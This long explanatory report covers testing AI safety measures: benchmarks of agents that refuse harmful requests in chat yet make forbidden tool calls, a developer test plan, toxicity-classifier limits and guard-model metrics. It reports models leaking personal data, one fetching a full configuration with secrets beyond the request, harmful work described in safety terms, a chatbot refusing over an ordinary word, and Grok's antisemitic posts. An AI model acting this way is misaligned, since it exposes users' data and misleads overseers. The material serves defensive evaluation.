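Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without enforcement, in which rules in code blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced leaks for all six models, by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. It did not detectably change the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call. The test could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 10 to 13 points, so enforcement may have had a smaller effect on attempts.

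The researchers present this as a lack of deterrence, but their method made the result very likely. The models had no indication that enforcement was on until it blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. To find out whether models learn from a block, a test would have to count what they attempt afterwards. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests 13 models on longer tasks and includes a related measure, the rate of failures after a refusal.

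The result is still useful to a developer who already blocks forbidden calls. If the blocking is reliable, the system's records may show no harm even though the model keeps attempting those calls. The log should therefore include every blocked attempt, so that developers can see how much the system depends on blocking to prevent harm.

### Limits of the GAP benchmark

GAP uses simulated tools that return all their data to anyone, with no login and no real consequences. The results therefore measure what the models attempt, not how much damage they would do under the limits of a real service. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counts as forbidden, so the benchmark can't distinguish a cautious query from a reckless one. The rules also apply to each call separately, so they would miss harm from a series of permitted calls.

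A program detected refusals by matching patterns such as "I cannot". GPT-5.2 classified a sample of the same replies and agreed with the program in 97.1% of cases. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the program had missed a refusal that GPT-5.2 recognised, so the real number of gaps is probably somewhat higher than the published number.

The controls also show how hard it is to label a call. In 147 of the 3,887 permitted runs (3.8%), a model made a forbidden call, and 92 of those runs were DeepSeek's. The researchers treat this as the false-positive rate of their rules. In one such run, the user had asked for a single setting. DeepSeek looked it up, then made a second call that returned the entire configuration, including secrets. The user had no harmful intent, but it was arguably correct to forbid the second call, because the model had interpreted a narrow request too broadly.

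### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares a model's words with its tool calls within one run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model that refuses a request in chat still makes an unsafe call when it receives the same request with tools.

The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each group contained a chat version of a request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Half of the prompts were harmless. Code checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without the required approval.

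*Conditioned divergence* is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. If *R* is the set of requests the model refused in chat and *U* is the set that led to an unsafe call, the divergence is |*R* ∩ *U*| / |*R*|. Because the measure includes only refused requests, a model's general willingness to refuse can't raise or lower it by itself.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests with an unsafe call, ordinary wording | Refused requests with an unsafe call, added pressure |
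|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of the requests it had refused. With added pressure, that number rose to about 190. Llama refused nearly the same number of requests in chat but made unsafe calls on less than half as many of them, so the refusal rate was a poor guide to which model acted more safely.

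Command R had the lowest divergence, but it also used tools the least. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. For harmless requests, it made a call 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. A developer who chose Command R for its low divergence might get an assistant that often fails to carry out harmless requests.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the models, which represent a prompt as long lists of numbers while processing it. They averaged these numbers separately over harmful and harmless chat requests, and used the difference between the two averages as a *refusal direction*. They could then score any prompt by how far its numbers lay in that direction.

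In all the models except Llama, the score was lower when the model had tools than when it received the matching request in chat. A low score also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time. This supports the idea that the signal behind refusals in chat is weaker when a model chooses an action.

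The researchers tested whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls by restoring it to its level in the chat version. This stopped 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. Where it worked, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. Raising the signal further eventually stopped nearly all unsafe calls, but it also stopped most useful ones or turned the output into nonsense.

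The weakened signal is therefore only part of the explanation. The direction is also uncertain, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more chat requests, not fewer. The prompts with tools also named those tools, while the chat prompts did not, so some of the divergence may come from the wording rather than the tools. All five models are open-weight and most are small, so the percentages should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

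### A test plan for an agent

Published rates come from other people's tools and instructions, and both can change the result. A developer therefore has to test the actual system. Suppose that Dana's developer wants to know whether her email assistant would misuse its permission to send:

1. **Define the forbidden calls.** The developer writes rules that a program can check, such as no message to an address outside the client list and no client's document in a message to somebody else. Writing the rules before the test prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the results.
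2. **Write each harmful request in two versions.** One goes to the assistant with its tools, and the other goes to the same model without them. The wording should be identical, which avoids the uncertainty in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. The set should include plain requests and role-play.
3. **Add permitted requests.** Each harmful request gets a twin that uses the same tool for a legitimate purpose, such as sending a client his own document. The developer records whether the assistant finished the work, not only whether it stayed within the rules. Vague requests belong here too, and a question to Dana counts as a good result.
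4. **Keep the system realistic but the tools harmless.** The model, system prompt, harness and tool descriptions should match the live assistant. The tools should record messages without sending them, so that a test can't reach a real person, as Anthropic's false tip to the police did.
5. **Repeat every request.** If the assistant fails in 5% of runs, three runs in a row will all look clean 86% of the time. With 60 runs, that chance falls below 5%. Sixty runs of one request reveal only how the assistant handles that request, so it is better to spread the runs over many different ones.
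6. **Score the calls first and the text second.** A forbidden call is a failure whatever the reply contains, and so is one that another safeguard blocked.

Suppose that the developer writes 40 harmful requests and runs each five times with tools:

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in the reply | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| Did not refuse | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

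The assistant failed in 26 runs, or 13%. A test that counted only refusals would have passed 14 of those 26. It would also have failed 24 runs in which the assistant did nothing forbidden. Somebody should read those 24, because the assistant may have handled the request sensibly or run out of steps before it could do harm.

The results on permitted requests are needed to interpret the 13% failure rate. If the assistant also completed 180 of 200 permitted runs, it is fairly useful and the failures need attention. If it completed only 60, its 174 safe runs may be due more to avoiding tools than to good judgement. If the model refuses a request in the version without tools but attempts a forbidden call when it has them, the failure appears only with tools, and a text-only test would have missed it.

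Code can score the calls, but judging the text usually takes another language model, which can be wrong. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated judge marked two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals, although the model had finished the harmful work and described it in safety terms. People found these errors only when they read the runs. A judge from the same company as the model might also be lenient toward it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) checked for this by giving 125 of GPT-4.1's responses to a Claude model as well as to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two judges agreed on 98.4% of them. A developer can do the same with a sample and read the cases where the judges disagree.

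*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested longer sessions by adding long stretches of irrelevant text to AgentHarm tasks, and describes the resulting refusals as unstable. Dana's developer could repeat part of the test with a full mailbox, since Yue's agent failed only on a large one.

Cost is seldom a good reason to skip these tests. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in API fees for their entire experiment, so a few hundred runs of similar length would cost a few dollars. The main burden is the time it takes to write good requests and read the results.

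## Toxicity scores and what they miss

Code can check a tool call against a rule, but many systems also produce text for people to read, such as customer replies or public posts. For years, the usual automatic check for such text has been a toxicity classifier.

### How ratings become a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment counts as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. A copy of Jigsaw's documentation, ModsysML's *Google*, describes how the company turned this idea into a score:

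1. Between three and ten crowd workers read each comment and marked whether it was toxic. If six out of ten did, the comment's label was 0.6.
2. Jigsaw trained a model on millions of these comments to predict the label from the text alone.
3. For a new comment, the model returns a score between 0 and 1.

A developer then chooses a *threshold*, and software blocks or holds any text that scores above it.

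According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. Even if Jigsaw's reading were right, the score would estimate how many people object to a text, not how much harm it does, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

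The labels also don't quite match the definition, which says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away. Raters could mark a comment as toxic for either reason. Toxic comments don't always drive people away. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose that a newspaper scores 1,000 comments from readers, and its moderators consider 100 of them toxic:

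| Threshold | Toxic comments held | Harmless comments held | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 65 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 30 of 100 | 3 of 900 | 70% | 0.3% |

If the newspaper raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, its moderators read 33 comments instead of 175, but it publishes 70 toxic comments instead of 15.

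The right threshold depends on what happens to text that scores above it. In The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for publishers, the default is 0.8. The software warns the commenter and offers a chance to reword, and a moderator decides only if the new version still scores too high, so a wrongful flag does little harm. Unitary, the company behind the open-source classifier Detoxify, advises developers in *How to select thresholds* to choose a threshold for each category of content using their own data, and to set it lower when misses matter more than false alarms.

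A classifier can be fairly good at telling hateful statements from harmless ones and still miss most of the hateful ones because its threshold is poorly set. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of statements in which the hate is mostly indirect, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it scored a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones.

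Sometimes no threshold works, because the score doesn't track what the user wants to measure. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of Congress. The best result at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33. (F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets caught with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect classifier gets 1.)

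### The rise and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after a surge in online harassment. It was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media.

Companies that build language models adopted it too. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that it had become the standard way to measure the toxicity of their models, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it.

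Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241 papers to find out what problems depending on Perspective had caused researchers. Of these papers, 83 tested Perspective alongside other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 were critiques of the tool.

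Some of these papers made claims that the scores could not support. They used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model, without acknowledging that these are different from toxicity. Hate speech, for example, attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as religion, whereas toxicity includes any kind of rudeness.

Results also changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective had rated 21,744 of them toxic in 2020, but in February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of the same openings toxic. The paper then rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark only about six months old. The ranking changed in 24 places, and one OpenAI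 model moved from 35th to 23rd.

A developer who tracks a chatbot's toxicity over time could make the same mistake. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The same precaution works for a single product, because if the scores of the fixed texts change, the classifier has changed.

A more serious problem arises when a company uses the same classifier to filter a model's training text and to grade the model. If the classifier wrongly rates harmless sentences in African-American English as toxic, the filter removes them and the model learns less of the dialect. The model may then score well partly because it avoids the dialect, and the company can't detect the mistake from the score. Vasserman described both uses in the same interview.

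Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training new classifiers, then evaluated those classifiers against Perspective. A classifier that had learned Perspective's errors would score higher for repeating them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, and nobody has measured how much it distorted later models.

No single tool is taking Perspective's place. The main candidates each have drawbacks:

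- Detoxify is open source, so a developer can keep using one version. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. The model behind its "latest" label can change, which could repeat the problem of silent retraining.
- Guard models let developers write their own policy, but results then depend on the wording, and developers seldom keep track of versions of it.
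- General language models can also judge comments. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software, this is the suggested replacement.

To help people compare successors with the old tool, the survey's researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

The closure could also break software whose owners don't know it uses Perspective. For example, garak, a program for testing language models, includes detectors that call Perspective. Anyone who runs an automated system should search it for such calls before the end of the year and check whether the system publishes or holds text when it receives no score.

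### Dialect and identity terms

Perspective's bias against certain identity terms became public in its first year, when harmless phrases such as "I am a gay black woman" received high toxicity scores. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that comments containing such phrases were often abusive in the training data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a similar bias against African-American English in academic classifiers.

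HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases from 2021, measures specific abilities of hate speech detectors, such as handling negation. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues recount that Perspective did better on it than academic models and showed no systematic bias against particular groups. But Perspective struggled with negated statements, replies that challenge hate, and *reclaimed* slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. HateCheck did not test dialects or indirect hate.

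The 2024 audit tested how identity terms affect toxicity scores, using 25,738 pairs of sentences built from templates and 9,190 pairs built from real posts. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one named a dominant group and the other a marginalised one, so any difference in score came from that term. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.6 to above a threshold of 0.8. Terms for Latino people lowered scores in most comparisons. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

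The likely cause is that 85% of the real posts containing these neutral identity terms were labeled as hate speech. A model trained on such posts can improve its predictions by treating the term itself as a sign of hate speech. In an extreme case, Google's text moderation service, a separate product from Perspective, flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful.

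The evidence on dialect is more limited. When the researchers read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts, they attributed 5% to 7% of the errors to dialect at four of the services and 1% at Google's. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a speaker of African-American English would have a harmless message blocked. A developer would need to measure that by scoring harmless messages from the system's intended users. The providers may also have changed their models since 2024.

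### Languages other than English

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million training records for Jigsaw's Perspective, heavily skewed towards English. Where Jigsaw had too few comments in another language, it machine-translated English ones, according to ModsysML's copy of the documentation. Translated comments probably lack many of the insults that native speakers use. In Jigsaw's own tests, the smaller version of the new model scored 0.977 for English and 0.794 for Indonesian, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

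Toxicity scores can be too low in one language and too high in another. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In a comparison of Twitter conversations and Wikipedia summaries, German text consistently scored as more toxic than text in other languages, even though encyclopedia summaries are rarely rude in any language. A company that uses one threshold for every language could hold back harmless German messages and publish abuse in Hindi. It should measure both error rates for each language it serves and have a person check messages in any language it hasn't tested.

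### Quoted abuse

People who report or challenge abuse often have to quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes many wrongful flags to models failing to distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and finds that teaching them the distinction helps. The paper also warns that people can disguise real abuse as a quotation, so exempting everything in quotation marks would be easy to exploit.

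In the 2024 audit, replies that challenged hate made up 6% to 9% of the wrongly flagged texts in the sample, depending on the service. Non-hateful uses of slurs accounted for another 23% of Perspective's errors.

A word can also set off a filter outside a quotation. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) describes a customer who asked the bank's chatbot about merging two accounts. The chatbot told him not to use words like "virgin". The bank apologised and removed the chatbot. It said the cause was more complicated than a ban on a single word, but did not explain further. Testing the chatbot with a few ordinary questions containing the company's name would have exposed the problem before a customer encountered it.

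### Politely worded harm

Classifiers do worst on hate that contains no rude words. The table compares Perspective with Amazon's service, one of the two most consistent in the audit. Half of the texts in each set were hateful or toxic:

| Test set | Perspective: wrongly flagged | Perspective: missed | Amazon: wrongly flagged | Amazon: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, openly abusive) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
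| HateXplain (short, openly abusive) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| SBIC (indirect, written by people) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen (indirect, partly machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

Perspective's low false-positive rate on Civil Comments may overstate how well it performs elsewhere, because Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, released that dataset and used similar data to build its products. OpenAI's service was the other consistent one, but its published miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen conflicts with its published accuracy of 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%.

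The researchers also measured how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. In the hateful statements that the services missed, pleasant or neutral words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores. Contempt expressed in cheerful language, whether by a person or a model, can therefore get past the filter even when no one intended to evade it.

### Text published without review

Jigsaw advises against using Perspective for fully automated moderation, because it will always make some mistakes and people need a way to correct them. A chatbot that replies to the public usually has no human reviewer.

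In January 2024, the parcel company DPD disabled part of its support chatbot after it swore at a customer. The company blamed an error after a system update the day before, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. A toxicity filter on the replies would probably have caught the swearing. It might well have let through the replies in which the chatbot, prompted by the customer, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and criticised it in a haiku. One post about the exchange had 800,000 views within a day.

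In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said it had since acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that xAI's earlier checks were missing or too weak, though xAI didn't describe them in the statement.

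xAI later traced the behaviour to an update on July 7 that had brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. These led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones (The Decoder summarises this part of the explanation). The update was live for 16 hours. A toxicity filter could have stopped the crudest posts, but coded ones might have passed, since a study cited in *Bye Bye Perspective API* found that Perspective could detect antisemitism only at a very basic level.

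Both companies blamed an update. A toxicity score can help detect a bad update even when it is unreliable for single posts. Suppose about one reply in 1,000 normally scores above the threshold. If 20 of the next 1,000 do, the software can stop publishing and alert someone, without deciding which of the 20 are abusive. For Grok, such an alarm might have made the 16 hours much shorter.

A company can also set a lower threshold for its own chatbot than for comments from the public, because blocking a harmless comment silences a person, while the application can replace a blocked reply with a standard message and offer a human agent.

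The developer should also test whether the filter scores the whole text. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation didn't mention, so an insult at the end of a long reply had no effect on the score. Scoring a long message twice, once with an insult at the beginning and once with the same insult at the end, would reveal such a limit.

### Two messages that no threshold can sort

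Suppose that a company's assistant sends and forwards messages, and a filter holds anything that scores above 0.8. The assistant writes an email to the whole sales team:

> Dear all, thank you for your patience. Here are this year's salaries: Priya $61,000, Tom $48,500, Elena $55,000. Have a lovely weekend!

It also receives a complaint from a customer, which it should forward to a manager. The customer spelled out the slur:

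> Your driver called me a [slur] in front of my children. I would like to make a formal complaint.

Suppose the salary email scores 0.02 and the complaint 0.85. The filter lets the assistant disclose three people's pay and holds back a customer's report of abuse. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because stopping the email would require a threshold below 0.02, which would hold back almost everything, while passing the complaint would require a threshold of at least 0.85.

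A better classifier might give the complaint a lower score, but it should still give the salary email a low one because the email isn't toxic. The email is harmful because the sales team has no right to the figures. The company can prevent the disclosure by denying the assistant access to payroll data or by checking the recipients of any message that contains such data. The assistant should still forward the complaint, using its high score only to add a warning about offensive language.

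Moderators can use toxicity scores to choose which comments to read first, and developers can use them to set when a chatbot falls back on a standard reply. The scores can't show whether a statement is true or whether the recipient is allowed to know it, because both depend on facts outside the text.

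## Measuring a guard model before relying on it

A *guard model* is a language model that a developer trains or prompts to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. If the policy forbids sharing people's pay, the model could flag a friendly email that reveals someone's salary, even though a toxicity classifier would pass it. It could also allow a complaint that a toxicity classifier would hold back for quoting abuse, if the policy lets customers quote abuse they are reporting. Its accuracy depends on the policy's wording, the messages and the threshold for labeling a message unsafe, so a developer has to measure it on the system it will protect.

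### A fixed list of hazards or a policy supplied at run time

Meta released an early guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists the model's four inputs: a numbered list of hazards with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the hazards involved. Requests and replies need separate judgments because a safe request can get an unsafe reply. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

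Meta trained Llama Guard on six hazards, including criminal planning and self-harm, though developers could put a different list in the prompt. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a fixed list of nine. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label besides safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context. An application can treat controversial content as unsafe (*strict* mode) or safe (*loose* mode). Most guards can judge a reply only once it is complete, so the user has to wait. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the assistant writes it, so the application can stop a reply halfway, but this version is somewhat less accurate.

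Other guards read a policy that the developer supplies with each message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a label. Shieldstral, a smaller model described in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), takes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and returns a score. It runs on a single 16 GB graphics card. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator has a built-in list but also accepts custom policies. Singh, Doshi and colleagues report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) that it judges a text under a custom policy in about 33 milliseconds. It can also write out its reasoning, but that takes longer and doesn't consistently improve accuracy.

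With a fixed list, the developer doesn't have to write a policy and the guard doesn't have to process one with every message. A policy supplied at run time is easier to change, but it may work less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labeled only 46.3% of texts correctly under every one of several policies. The test was hard, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model scored 43.2%. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, with smaller classifiers to select the content it checks.

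### Precision, recall and F1

Let TP be the number of harmful messages that a guard flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless messages it flags. Three measures are common:

- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful messages that the guard catches.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

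Suppose that a support chat receives 100,000 messages a week, 100 of them harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Recall is 90%, but only 90 of the 2,088 flagged messages are harmful, so precision is about 4%. If people review the alarms, they have to read about 23 to find one harmful message. At a minute each, reading all 2,088 takes about 35 hours a week. If the guard blocks messages automatically, it blocks 1,998 harmless messages to stop 90 harmful ones.

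The F1 here is 8%. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same guard with the same error rates would flag 900 harmful and 20 harmless ones, for an F1 of 94%. Only the share of harmful messages, called the *base rate*, has changed. Developers should ask what share of a test set was harmful before they trust a published F1 or precision.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared Polish guards on 3,000 prompts from real users. The published percentages imply that their own guard flagged 85 prompts, 66 of them correctly. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a rival of the same size, flagged 206, 65 of them correctly, so it found almost as many harmful prompts but raised more than seven times as many false alarms. Only 11.4% of the smallest Qwen3Guard's flags were correct.

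*Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish guard, points out that a model that flags many texts can still score well on a test set such as PolyGuard-PL. In that set, 43.7% of the texts are harmful, compared with a few percent of the real prompts. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms may also be correct under its own longer list of hazards.

F1 can also give the same score to guards that suit different uses, even when the base rate is right. On a test set with 100 harmful messages, one guard might catch 90 and raise 50 false alarms, while another catches 60 and raises none. Both have an F1 of 75%, but the first suits a team with reviewers and a lot to lose from a miss, while the second suits a chat that blocks messages automatically. F1 doesn't help a developer choose between them because it fixes the relative weight of misses and false alarms in advance.

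Reflection's Iris Content Guard, released in November 2026, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 fixed hazards. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model prompted to act as a guard. Their F1 scores on harmful requests were almost equal, at 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek. When the researchers set each threshold so that the guard flagged at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so raising its threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removed many correct ones. Reflection wrote the benchmark, and the test used the policy Iris was trained on, which probably helped Iris. Even a 5% limit would be too loose for the support chat, where it would allow 4,995 false alarms a week.

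### Writing the policy and collecting examples

An evaluation starts with the policy, which determines what counts as an error. Qwen3Guard's results depend heavily on which policy the test follows. On the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is more permissive, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3% compared with 68.8% in strict mode.

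A useful policy includes borderline examples from the business itself. A pharmacy's assistant needs to answer questions about overdoses that a toy shop's assistant could decline. The wording also needs testing, because a longer policy isn't always better. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, asked general models to classify 1,400 requests. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a one-line instruction and 86.1% with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, improving from 74.5% to 84.5%.

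The examples should come from the real deployment. A random sample measures false alarms best, but it contains too few harmful messages to measure recall. In the support chat, 5,000 random messages would include about five harmful ones. The developer can add more from user complaints, past incidents, and a search with the guard's threshold set very low. The search alone would make recall look too high, because it misses harmful messages that score below even that threshold.

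Developers can also generate examples with a language model, but a guard from the same family may recognise that model's style. Waibl and colleagues suspected this when a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, some of which were written by another model built on Mistral. After a different model paraphrased the generated requests, the figure fell to 94%.

Adding harmful messages to the test set raises their share, so precision measured on that set no longer applies to the live system. The developer can correct for this by calculating precision as *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the real share of harmful messages. For the support chat this gives 4%, as before. If 1% of messages were harmful instead of 0.1%, precision would be 31%.

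### Labels that people disagree about

At least two people should label each example without seeing the other's answer. Their overall agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 1,000 messages as harmful, but only 10 messages are marked by both. They agree on 98% of all the messages, but on only a third of the 30 that at least one of them marked. It is therefore better to report agreement on the messages that at least one person marked, and to read the disputed ones. Many disputes will come from an unclear sentence in the policy, which the developer can fix before testing any guard.

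Raters will still disagree about some texts. For Bielik Guard, more than 1,500 volunteers rated the texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings on average. The researchers counted a text as harmful in a category if at least 60% of its raters did. They trained the guard on the percentages rather than yes-or-no labels so that it could learn which cases were controversial.

Language models can do some of the labelling, but people should check a sample. The panel of models that labelled training data for Iris agreed with the majority vote of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. Public test sets contain doubtful labels too, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes a substantial share of guards' apparent errors to disputed labels. A difference of one or two points between guards may therefore be very weak evidence that one is better.

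### Choosing a threshold and testing it on new data

The threshold should depend on how many alarms the team can review. If the support chat's reviewers can read 200 alarms a week and 90 of those are real, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.1%. Different hazards may also need different responses. For example, Wróbel and colleagues suggest that an application respond to messages about self-harm by offering sources of support instead of just blocking them.

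The same researchers show that a stricter threshold can reduce false alarms but miss more toxic prompts. After they corrected how their smaller model handled crime, false alarms on the 3,000 real prompts fell from 36 to 19, and correct alarms fell from 74 to 66. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall dropped from 70.2% to 55.7%. A developer who looked only at the improved precision would have missed this drop in recall.

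The final test needs examples that played no part in choosing the policy, the guard or the threshold. Qwen3Guard's published average shows how much this can matter. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 90.0% across seven English test sets of requests when each set is scored with whichever mode did better on it. A real application has to choose its mode before the messages arrive. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival called PolyGuard.

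The test also needs enough examples. If a guard catches 90 of 100 harmful messages, its true recall could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. If it raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week in the support chat. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

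Developers should repeat the test whenever the guard, its policy or the model it protects changes, because a newer model can perform worse in some respects. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 (12.5% vs. 15.9%) but caught fewer attacks (86.4% vs. 90.5%). *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that its operators update as new threats appear. They build a separate test set for each new threat, mostly from live traffic, and rerun six public benchmarks to check that the update hasn't damaged the guard's older abilities.

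### Detection, delay and price

BELLS-O is useful for making a shortlist because none of its authors sells guards and it measures speed and cost as well as accuracy. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. An earlier study from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that general models consistently beat five commercial guards. BELLS-O no longer finds a clear winner for ordinary harmful content. These five systems caught the most harmful replies, and the differences in their detection rates are too small to be meaningful:

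| System | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Delay per reply | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general model) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
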